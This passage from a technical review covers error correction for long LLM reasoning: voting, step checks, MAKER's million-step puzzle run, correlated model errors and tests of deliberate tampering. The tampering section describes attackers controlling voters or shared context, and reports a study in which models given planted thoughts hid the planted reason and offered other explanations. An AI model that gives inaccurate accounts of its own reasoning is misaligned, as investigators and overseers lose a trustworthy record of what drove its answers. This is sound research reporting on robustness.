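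Checking each step can take far fewer model calls than majority voting. Suppose a step has two possible results and the model gets it right 80% of the time. For a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps, each step can fail only 0.001% of the time. A majority vote among 53 independent attempts at each step is enough, according to a formula that Sun derives, and takes 53,000 calls in total. With a perfect check, the model repeats a step until the result passes. This takes an average of 1.25 attempts per step, or 1,250 calls in total, plus the same number of checks.

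When checks are expensive, it can be cheaper to check less often and go back to the last good point after a failure. In a simple version of this problem, each step goes wrong with probability a, a check costs as much as v steps, and the model checks after every m steps. The cost per completed step is

(m + v) / [m(1 − a)ᵐ]

With a = 1% and v = 1, each finished step takes an average of 2.02 steps of work if the model checks after every step, 1.22 if it checks after every ten and 2.76 if it checks after every hundred. The best interval balances the work of checking against the work thrown away after an error. If a check takes four times as much work, that interval roughly doubles, from 9 or 10 steps to 18.

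Zhao and colleagues derived a law of this kind and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. They made forecasts from one set of data and tested them on another. For every level of resources per check that they tried, the forecasts identified the interval between checks that used the fewest resources overall. A program did the checking, so the result applies most directly to tasks where a program can tell whether a stretch of work is right.

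Other tasks depend on imperfect checks. *Odds Law* (2026) compares problem-solving with von Neumann's circuits, with the checker's quality in place of the gates' quality. It measures the checker's quality by a likelihood ratio. When the checker accepts a piece of work, this ratio is the rate at which it accepts right work divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong work. If a checker accepts 90% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3. Its acceptance turns even odds that a step is right into odds of 3 to 1, and a second, independent acceptance makes them 9 to 1.

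A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however many times the check is repeated. The three language models that Taşaltı and colleagues used as judges had ratios of about 1, because they accepted solutions with a planted wrong number about as often as the original solutions. Adding more of the same checks would have used more compute without helping to catch errors like these.

### Reasoning that builds on earlier reasoning

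In von Neumann's circuits, a designer decides what each gate depends on and how many copies there are. Reasoning usually grows without such a plan, as each new step builds on whatever earlier steps seem useful. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) models this kind of growth as a cumulative knowledge process, with examples such as scientific papers that rely on earlier papers and software that relies on earlier code. Applying the model to a chain of thought is an analogy.

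Each unit of knowledge is a node, and the nodes it builds on are its parents. A new node is faulty, meaning its own derivation is wrong, with probability e. A node is false if it is faulty or if any node it depends on, directly or indirectly, is faulty. The same distinction appears in Guo and colleagues' sorting example, where a correct swap in a wrong list still gives a wrong list.

With probability p, adding a new node triggers a check of its ancestors, up to k levels back. If the check finds a faulty node, or one already marked as false, it marks that node and every node on the path down to the new one as false. Marked nodes get no more children. Other nodes that depend on the same fault stay unmarked until a later check reaches them.

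A small example shows why this matters.

| Step | Builds on | Own derivation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Sound | True |
| 2 | Step 1 | Faulty | False |
| 3 | Step 2 | Sound | False |
| 4 | Step 2 | Sound | False |
| 5 | Step 3 | Sound | False |

Suppose step 6 builds on step 5. A check of depth one looks only at step 5, whose own derivation is sound, and finds no fault. A check of depth three goes back through steps 5 and 3 to step 2, finds the fault, and marks steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. Step 4 is still unmarked, so the next step may build on it and carry the error further. A check of depth two on that step would reach step 2 through step 4 and mark this branch too.

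Ben-Eliezer and colleagues studied networks in which every node has one parent and nodes with more children are more likely to gain another. In the simplest version, the first node is faulty and every later derivation is sound. Checking at least 6/7 of new nodes (about 86%) to a depth of five or more eventually marks everything that depends on the error. Checking a quarter or fewer leaves a positive probability that the error survives forever, however deep the checks go. The outcome between those rates is unknown. The error can survive at any checking rate below 100% if the depth is two.

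In *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024) extend the model to nodes with several parents, other patterns of growth, and adversaries. At each step, with probability q, an adversary adds a node, chooses up to r parents for it and decides whether it is faulty. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that if q is small enough, then for any error rate e below 100% there are a checking rate below 100% and a fixed depth that eliminate errors, meaning that checks eventually mark each fault and everything built on it, although new faults keep arising.

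Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much tampering the process can withstand. In the earlier one-parent network, the error rate (e) is 10%, and 90% of new nodes (p) are checked to a depth of five. If the adversary can attach each node to one parent, the conditions of the proof hold as long as the adversary adds no more than 3.7% of the nodes. Without an adversary, another of their results limits the average number of undetected false nodes at any time to e(1 − p)/(1 − e) times the average number of true ones. In this network, that means at most about one undetected false node for every 90 true ones, on average.

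The theorem also covers checks that miss some faults. If a check that reaches a faulty node recognizes the fault with probability s, then p·s replaces p in the conditions. The simplest version requires this product to be at least 6/7, so with s = 90%, the process has to check about 95% of new nodes. If s is below 6/7, even checking every node doesn't meet the proof's requirement.

If the language model QwQ-32B recognized faults in single steps as often as it found first errors in von Recum and colleagues' tests, it could meet the condition on problems about objects changing hands but would miss it on bracket problems. Errors on bracket problems might still be corrected, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

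### Why deeper checks can't replace frequent ones

Brandenberger and colleagues also prove that errors survive with positive probability whenever p is less than e, no matter how deep the checks go. They track the number of sources in the part of the network that depends on one original fault. A source is either an undetected faulty node or a sound node with a parent already marked as false, like step 4 after the first check in the example. As long as a source remains, some of the error is undetected.

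Consider a new node that attaches to this part of the network, and a kind of check that stops at the first source it finds:

- With probability e(1 − p), the new node is faulty and no check takes place, which adds one source.
- With probability (1 − e)p, the new node is sound and comes with a check, which removes at most one source.
- If the node is faulty and comes with a check, the check marks it at once and the number of sources stays the same.
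- If the node is sound and no check takes place, the number also stays the same.

The average change is therefore at least

e(1 − p) − (1 − e)p = e − p

If faults are more common than checks, the number of sources tends to grow. Early checks may still remove them all, so survival has a positive probability but isn't certain. A deeper check can find sources farther away but still removes only one, so depth doesn't appear in the formula. Adversaries can't reverse the trend, since the nodes they add never remove a source. If the process decides separately for each parent whether to check, the formula uses p times the average number of parents instead of p.

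Unlike a language model's checks, the checks in these theorems never mark a sound derivation as faulty. In the experiments with stated confidence, doubt led models to abandon correct steps. The pattern of growth also differs, because steps in a chain of thought often build on the most recent ones. Brandenberger and colleagues list growth that depends on a node's age as an open problem. A guarantee that holds only eventually is of little use to a model that has to answer after a fixed number of steps. The limit on the share of false nodes is more relevant, since it holds at every point in the process.

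Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that their process needs only a constant amount of extra work per node, whereas von Neumann's circuits need an amount that grows with their size. The difference is presumably due to the checks, which compare each result directly with the truth, while a majority gate can only compare copies that might all be wrong. Zhao and colleagues' results for language models show the same contrast between comparing attempts and checking them.

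### Agents that sometimes give no answer

Large tasks often involve several language-model agents, each working on one part, and tests that check whether the parts fit together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models such a system on the codes that protect data sent over unreliable channels. In this model, a task consists of many true-or-false claims, and each agent is responsible for one. An agent may abstain, a test may fail to run, and a message between them may get lost.

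When an agent abstains, the remaining information can sometimes show whether its step is correct. In one of their examples, a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the third step wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). If the first two steps are known to be right and a test of the first three together fails, the third must be wrong, even if the agent responsible for it abstained. If the test had passed, it would have confirmed all three steps.

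Their main theorem predicts what share of the claims stays unresolved in a very large random network. The method, density evolution, follows the probability x that a claim is unresolved from one round of messages to the next. It is easiest to follow when each test is a parity check, which reports whether the number of true claims it covers is odd or even. Suppose each test covers six claims and each claim appears in three tests. A test can settle a claim only if the test runs and the other five claims are known. If agents abstain with probability v and tests fail to run with probability c, then

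xₜ₊₁ = v[1 − (1 − c)(1 − xₜ)⁵]²

The expression in square brackets is the probability that one test fails to settle the claim. It is squared because the message to any one test uses only the other two tests, so that no test receives its own information back.

A small change in one part of the system can take the network from resolving nearly every claim to leaving many unresolved. If all the tests run, the network resolves essentially all claims when 40% of agents abstain, but at 45% it gets stuck with about 32% unresolved. The threshold is about 43%, and it is lower when some tests don't run. If 20% of them don't run, about 26% of the claims stay unresolved even at 40% abstention.

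The parity case reproduces a standard result from coding theory, which is a good sign for the more general theorem. But the theorem assumes that any answer an agent or test gives is correct, and Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that it doesn't cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures. An injected error is a confidently wrong message, so their thresholds don't show how much false reasoning a network of language models can withstand. They do apply to systems whose parts reliably abstain when they don't know, such as a proof checker that runs out of time. The network also has to be sparse, with few short loops, because loops can leave small groups of claims that further rounds can't resolve.

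### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of these results require failures to be independent, or nearly so. Çapuni and Gács, for example, assume that any three given faults occur together with probability at most ε³, which is 0.1% when ε = 10%. Several attempts by the same language model can violate this assumption badly. Suppose each of three attempts is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from a misreading of the question that affects every attempt. All three then fail together at least 5% of the time. A majority vote is wrong in 5.8% of cases, compared with 2.8% if the errors were independent, and adding more attempts cannot bring that rate below 5%.

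Attempts within one chain of thought are even less independent, because the model has the first attempt in its context while it writes the second. Repeating a value helps protect a circuit against errors, but it can make a model more likely to accept a wrong value, as Yee and colleagues found with GPT-4. A single planted passage can also affect every later attempt, because the attempts share a context.

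Thresholds also require the error rate to stay below a limit throughout the computation, but a model's error rate can rise as it works. Guo and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's error rate on the sorting task started at 2% and rose by 0.1 percentage points per step. If a majority gate's error rate rose the same way, it would pass the threshold of 1/6 after about 147 steps. From then on, a scheme that had worked well at the start would add more errors than it corrected.

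Voting also depends on an agreed set of symbols. Every line in von Neumann's circuits carries a 0 or a 1, so a gate can compare its inputs directly. Final answers are also easy to compare if they are numbers or multiple-choice letters. Intermediate steps are harder to compare because two correct steps may use different words, combine different operations or follow different methods. Voting on them requires first deciding which ones mean the same thing, and that decision can also be wrong.

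Voting can be more reliable when there are more possible answers, because wrong answers are less likely to match. Tan and colleagues show this for gates with many inputs, assuming that an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong symbols. Suppose three independent attempts are each wrong 30% of the time. With two possible answers, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a wrong answer wins a majority only 2.9% of the time. In another 18.7% of cases all three attempts differ, which at least reveals a problem. But if every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, the majority is again wrong 21.6% of the time.

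## Adding votes and checks

Voting works best when the attempts are separate, easy to compare and unlikely to share a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that makes several separate calls to a language model for every step and votes on the replies. MAKER completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

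### One step per call

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. Twenty disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs and have to move to another, one at a time, with no disk ever resting on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER works as follows:

1. A program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
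2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is too long or has the wrong format.
4. The program counts each remaining reply as a vote and keeps calling the model until one answer leads every other by k votes.
5. The program passes the winning move and position to the next step and drops all the other text.

With k = 3, the votes A, B, A, A, A decide the step in favor of A, four to one. An ordinary program counts the votes and, unlike the majority gates in von Neumann's circuits, adds practically no errors.

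Dropping the old text keeps earlier mistakes in reasoning from influencing later steps. But if a wrong position wins a vote, the next step treats it as correct. MAKER has no way to go back, so its reliability depends on getting every vote right.

Meyerson and colleagues discard long replies because they found that the model was wrong in about 10% of replies over roughly 700 tokens, but in only about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk under another as movable, then produced circular arguments until it reached the output limit. A malformed reply can also indicate faulty reasoning, so the program requests a new one instead of repairing the format.

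### How large a lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Exchanging right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. For s steps, the probability that every vote is right is

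P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99 and a lead of k votes, the odds that a step is correct are 99ᵏ to 1. A lead of 3 gives odds of about 970,000 to 1, so a run of a million steps would contain about one error on average and succeed 36% of the time. A lead of 4 gives odds of about 96 million to 1, and the same run would succeed 99% of the time.

Each extra vote of lead makes an error 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. This is why the required lead grows with the logarithm of s. For a target success rate t, k has to be at least

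ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. The table applies both formulas to a million steps with a target of 95%.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

Stopping as soon as the lead is large enough saves many votes. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps at 80% accuracy, this rule takes about 15 votes per step on average, while a fixed majority vote takes 53.

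Giving each call more than one step quickly becomes expensive. If a call covers m steps, a vote is right only if all m are right, which has probability pᵐ. Most of the wrong votes differ from one another, so the program has to collect many replies before one answer pulls ahead. With c as the cost of generating one step, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

c·s·k / [pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)]

The factor 1/pᵐ⁻¹ grows exponentially with m. At 99% accuracy per step, it is 2.7 for calls of 100 steps, 151 for 500 and about 23,000 for 1,000. Longer calls need a slightly smaller lead because there are fewer votes to win, but the smaller lead saves far fewer replies than the factor adds.

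### The million-step run

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and set k = 3, a lead large enough for a 95% chance of success if the model errs in less than about 0.36% of its votes. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, so nearly all the cost came from those rounds. In earlier tests that the paper cites, leading models working in a single response managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

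Three features of the task made this possible:

- The prompt contained a strategy that determines every move, so the model never had to plan.
- The position of the disks and the previous move fit in a few lines and contain everything a later step needs.
- Each step has one right answer, which a program can match exactly.

Most proofs, research reports and large programs lack at least one of these. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle directly. Their run tests whether a model can reliably carry out instructions for a very long time, but provides little evidence about whether it can find the right instructions.

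In a preliminary experiment, gpt-4.1-mini also had to decide how to divide the problem. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. The system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This relaxes the requirement that the steps be known in advance, but multiplication still has one right answer and an obvious way to break it up.

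### Where to vote or check

Other tasks may need a different form of redundancy. The main options differ in what they require and in which errors get through.

| Method | What it needs | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on whole answers | Comparable final answers, with the right one more common than any other | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| Vote on each step | A known division into comparable steps | A mistake that most votes share at one step, or a flawed plan |
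| Check each step | A checker that distinguishes right steps from wrong ones | Wrong steps that the checker accepts |
| Retry from an accepted result | A good checker and a result that contains all the later steps need | Earlier errors that the checker accepted, or missing information |

Voting on whole answers, known as self-consistency, is the easiest method to set up. It samples several complete chains and takes the most common final answer. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as more samples are drawn from one model, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. If that share is 80%, a thousand samples per problem will still leave 20% of the problems wrong.

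Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, examined majority-vote failures in three open-weight reasoning models (an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking). They sampled 16 solutions from each model for each of 150 competition problems. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so in most failures even a perfect judge could not have picked it out.

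They then collected eight more replies and replaced the original answer if enough of the new replies agreed on a different one. Eight more chains of thought from the same model rarely changed anything. Programs that the model wrote and a computer ran were more useful: when at least six of the eight had to agree, they corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and replaced no correct ones. Replies from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 per 100, but no combination of two models was clearly more accurate than the better of the two alone.

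Training or prompting a model to reason affects voting in two opposing ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But the models also made fewer mistakes. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly canceled. Giving more weight to confident answers did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset.

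Voting on whole answers fails on long tasks where every step must be right. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting on each step avoids this problem, but only if a program or a person can supply the steps.

### Checking the steps

A checker can catch an error that most attempts make, as long as it doesn't make the same error. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compares checking with voting. Its system rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, has language models judge each step, and gives an answer only if the steps pass. The system attempted 100 difficult science questions three times, using Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b.

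| Method | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers right |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no checks | 100% | 56.3% |
| Checking each step | 35% | 87.6% |
| Vote among 8 answers | 35% | 82.9% |

The methods in the last two rows use similar numbers of output tokens, since eight ordinary answers take about as many as one checked answer. Checking scored 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 8.2 points lower to 18.5 points higher, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

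Many of the refusals occurred because the system never produced a valid series of steps to judge. This ended 52 of 88 completed attempts in a diagnostic run on another 14-billion-parameter configuration. An outside language model, working without the answer key, rejected the reasoning behind 25 of the 105 accepted solutions even though their answers were right. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, so some of the rejections may be mistakes.

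Checking only the points where solutions disagree takes less work. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge several solutions into a tree. Steps with the same meaning share a branch, and a model compares the branches wherever they split. With Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting.

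The method did best where voting always fails. On GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. It can't help when every solution contains the same wrong step, because the tree doesn't split there and the method doesn't check that step.

### Restarting from an accepted result

If a solution fails at step 90 of 100, starting over repeats 89 steps that may have been right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure that saves each accepted result and retries only the next step. The model makes up to R attempts at each step, and the procedure keeps the first one that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects all R, the task stops.

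Let ρ be the probability that the checker rejects an attempt, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. If neither rate exceeds these values while all the earlier steps are right, the probability of getting all N steps right is at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

More retries lower the chance that the procedure runs out of attempts (the term ρᴿ). They don't reduce α, because each new attempt gives a wrong result another chance to pass. In MAKER, by contrast, requiring a larger vote lead before accepting an answer makes the accepted answer more accurate.

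In an example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Unlimited retries would raise the guarantee only to 98.0%. If 1% of accepted results were wrong, the guarantee would be 37% even with unlimited retries.

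Long tasks therefore need a very good checker. For a 95% chance that all 100 steps of a task are right, no more than about 0.05% of accepted results can be wrong. If the model gets 80% of its attempts right, the checker must be about 490 times as likely to accept a right result as a wrong one. With a ratio of 3, as in the earlier example from *Odds Law*, 7.7% of accepted results would be wrong.

The check also has to cover everything the procedure saves. If it tests only an intermediate answer but the next call also receives the reasoning, an error in that reasoning can enter the context unchecked. Saving only the answer avoids this but may omit an assumption that later steps need.

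Liu and colleagues didn't test these guarantees. They gave four DeepSeek-R1 distillations pairs of unrelated math problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt omitted the first problem's solution, 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. Because the problems were unrelated, the 21-point gain with the answer can't come from reusing a needed result. The prompts also contained different instructions, which may explain the gain.

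### When voters make the same mistake

MAKER's success formula assumes that votes fail independently and that every step is equally hard. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the first two votes should both be wrong on only about one of the 1,048,575 steps. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that no setting they used should produce more than one or two such steps. They found many more when they allowed long replies, especially if a program repaired malformed ones. Discarding malformed replies lowered the count, which suggests that some of the shared errors came from the same kind of confusion that produced the malformed replies.

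One step needed 18 votes. In the sample replies for that step, the model twice mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted the replies as separate answers, which split the votes for the illegal move and helped the right answer win. Both positions had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a simple rule check would have rejected them without a vote.

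A few hard steps can ruin a long run while hardly affecting average accuracy. Suppose that on one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 3, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time, so the whole run succeeds at most 23% of the time. Raising k to 4 makes the wrong answer win 84% of the time.

Using different models only partly reduces shared errors. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three models decided how 1,189 yes-or-no prediction-market questions had turned out. Two were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The third is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the method description and as GPT-4o in the results. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both models always fail on the same questions.

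Each of the three models was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent. Of the unanimous answers, 11.7% were wrong, compared with the 1% that independence predicts. All three models had the same search results, so missing or misleading evidence could cause errors in all three at once. Their errors might have been less correlated if they had used separate sources.

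Letting the models read each other's reasoning did not solve the problem. Accuracy in that version of the test was 76.1%, which Kota blames on persuasive wrong arguments. But the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading the others' reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so almost all of the loss must have been present before the exchange.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured correlations more widely, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgment. They estimated latent correlations, which are correlations between hidden scores assumed to produce the votes. The average between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. When each model is right half the time, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 between the errors themselves,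 so these models' errors were less correlated than those of Kota's models. For repeated samples from the same model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such samples hardly helped.

Any positive correlation of this kind leaves some error that more voters can't remove, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also proves. In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, if each voter is 80% accurate and the latent correlation is 0.6, the majority would still be wrong 13.9% of the time with infinitely many votes.

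As in the earlier example of a misread question, a shared failure is enough to create such a floor. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, suppose that each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, however, something misleads all the voters, such as a false source, and each is then wrong 80% of the time. If H is the majority's error rate under normal conditions, its overall error rate is

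0.9H + 0.1(1 − H) = 0.1 + 0.8H

| Voters | Majority wrong, no shared failures | Majority wrong, shared failures in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 10.0% |

Adding voters drives H toward zero, but the error rate can't fall below 10%. In the misleading cases, voting raises the chance of error from 80% to nearly 100%.

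A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

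A checker with different weaknesses from the voters can reduce the errors that voting leaves, but it has to check the right cases. Krishnamaneni and Kurni find that checking close votes first works when misled voters are wrong 80% of the time. When they are wrong 90% of the time, many of the misleading cases produce unanimous votes, so checking close votes first leaves 10.0% of answers wrong, compared with 9.4% for the same number of random checks. These figures assume that the checker errs only 2% of the time. If the same source always misleads the checker too, checking every answer leaves 11.8% wrong, slightly more than the nine voters get wrong without a checker.

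### Estimating the result before a full run

A small trial can supply the numbers for MAKER's formulas. Meyerson and colleagues sampled random steps, gave the model the correct position at each one and compared its reply with the known answer. The share of right replies gives p, and the share that survives the length and format rules gives v. If c is now the average cost of one call, the full run costs about

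c·s·k / [v(2p − 1)]

Suppose a million-step task uses a model that costs $0.001 per call, is right 99% of the time and gives a valid reply 95% of the time. With k = 4, the run costs about $4,300. A model that is right 99.9% of the time needs only k = 3, but if it costs three times as much per call, the run costs about $9,500. Meyerson and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Among the proprietary models they compared, gpt-4.1-nano had the cheapest tokens and o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost.

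It is worth checking how much the plan depends on the estimate of p. If the true accuracy in this example is 98% instead of 99%, the chance of success with k = 4 falls from 99% to 84%. Raising k to 5 restores it to over 99% but takes about a quarter more votes. The trial should include steps from every part of the task, since some parts may be harder.

To look for correlated errors, the tester should call the model at least twice on each sampled step. If e is the error rate and b the share of steps on which both calls are wrong, the correlation between the errors is

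(b − e²) / [e(1 − e)]

With an error rate of 1%, two independent calls should both fail on about one step in 10,000. If both fail on 20 steps in 10,000, the correlation between their errors is 0.19. The tester should then call the model many more times on those 20 steps to see whether the right answer is still the most common. If it isn't, a larger k will make a wrong answer more likely to win the vote, and the step needs a different prompt, another model or a program that can check it.

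Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with the model always failing on about 300 steps in a million. A trial of this size can therefore estimate p well, but it can't show that a million-step run is safe.

For votes on whole answers, the tester also needs to know how often wrong answers match. Althoubi measures this with an index, the fraction of all pairs of wrong answers to a problem that match. If four attempts give the wrong answers 7, 7, 7 and 9, three of the six pairs match, so the index is 0.5. The closer the index is to 1, the less a vote can gain from wrong answers being split among different values.

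When several models vote, the tester can estimate the correlations between them on half of the trial questions and check whether these predict the group's errors on the other half. Li and Hai did this with their 28 models. Predictions that included the correlations explained 96.7% of the variation in the cost of the groups' errors, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence.

A checker needs its own trial to measure what share of the results it accepts are wrong. For a 100-step task with a 95% target, that share has to be below about 0.05%. Showing this takes about 6,000 accepted results without a single error, each verified by a more reliable method. If that is impractical, a tester can't justify relying on the checker for such a task.

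## Testing resistance to deliberate tampering

Inserting errors at randomly chosen steps gives an estimate of how often a system fails by accident. It is a poor guide to deliberate tampering because an attacker chooses the error, where to put it, and how closely it imitates the model's writing.

### Attackers and chance

MAKER accepted a move once one answer led by three votes, so its million-step run took at least 3.1 million replies. If one reply in a million went wrong at random, two wrong replies would almost never occur at the same step, and the run would succeed. An attacker who controlled the first three replies at a single step would alter about the same share of replies, but the run would certainly fail.

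The table shows the same comparison for a majority vote among three. Voters the attacker doesn't control are wrong 1% of the time, and all wrong votes are for the same answer.

| Situation | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Three independent voters | 0.03% |
| The attacker controls one voter | 1.99% |
| The attacker controls two voters | 100% |
| All three read one false statement, and each follows it 90% of the time | 97.2% |

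In the last row, the attacker controls a passage in the shared context but none of the voters, and voting raises the attack's chance of success from 90% to 97.2%. Guarantees that allow for adversaries, such as the one Brandenberger and colleagues proved for networks of knowledge, therefore depend on a limit to how much an adversary can add.

An average across kinds of error also understates what an attacker can achieve by choosing the kind that spreads most often. In Jia and Mu's experiment on multistep arithmetic, changed numbers spread in 64.5% of Gemma-2-9B-IT's continuations, while an equal mix of changed numbers and false statements would have spread in about 42%.

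A tampering test should report the share of problems on which the model withstood every injection, and how many injections the tester tried, because the average alone doesn't show how well the model resists repeated attempts. Suppose a tester tries 20 different injections on each problem, and the model withstands 95% of all the injections. If the failures are independent, the model withstands all 20 on only about 36% of problems. If the same 5% of problems fail every time, it withstands all 20 on 95% of problems.

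### Thoughts planted in the text

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted thoughts in the reasoning of three open-weight models and then asked the models to explain their answers. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without a planted thought, the models nearly always included one particular item in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists. The planted thought told the model to leave that item out and gave either a plausible reason or an extreme one, hatred of humans.

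For each request, the researchers sampled 100 answers from each model with no planted thought and 100 more with each kind of planted thought, for a total of 45,000. They then asked the model why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item included, no planted thought | Item included, extreme reason | Item included, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme | Disclosed, plausible |
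|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Planted thoughts changed most answers. When the thought contained an extreme reason, the three models failed to acknowledge it in over 90% of cases on average, and Qwen3-235B in 82%. They usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to represent diverse fields.

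The disclosure rates may be too low for DeepSeek-R1. In one place the paper describes asking the question only when the item was missing, and in another it describes asking after all 30,000 answers with a planted thought. If the second description is right, the rates count many DeepSeek-R1 answers that included the item and so had nothing to disclose. Counting only the lists that left the item out would raise the model's rate to about 7% for extreme reasons and as much as 63% for plausible ones. At 63%, the model would have acknowledged a plausible reason in most of those cases.

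These effects are far larger than those of a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that a list of great scientists has no right answer. The model has no calculation to redo, and a list without Einstein isn't clearly wrong. Hao and colleagues chose such questions because they make a change easy to measure, so the rates they found shouldn't be applied to mathematics.

Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the planted reason. The models apparently could have reported it, since one of the few disclosures refers to an instruction in the model's private thinking. As evidence of a systematic pattern, they report that Qwen3-8B's activations during its explanations correlated with directions for sycophancy (up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). These are the highest values among the 50 items, so they are weak evidence of anything like a motive. A model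 might instead just be giving the most ordinary reason for leaving someone off a list. Either way, an investigator who asks the model what happened will usually get the wrong answer.

Current models may be less susceptible. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Some effects had weakened but not disappeared, including susceptibility to prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a web page, carries instructions that redirect a model. Hao and colleagues also did not test any closed models.

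### Changes to the internal state

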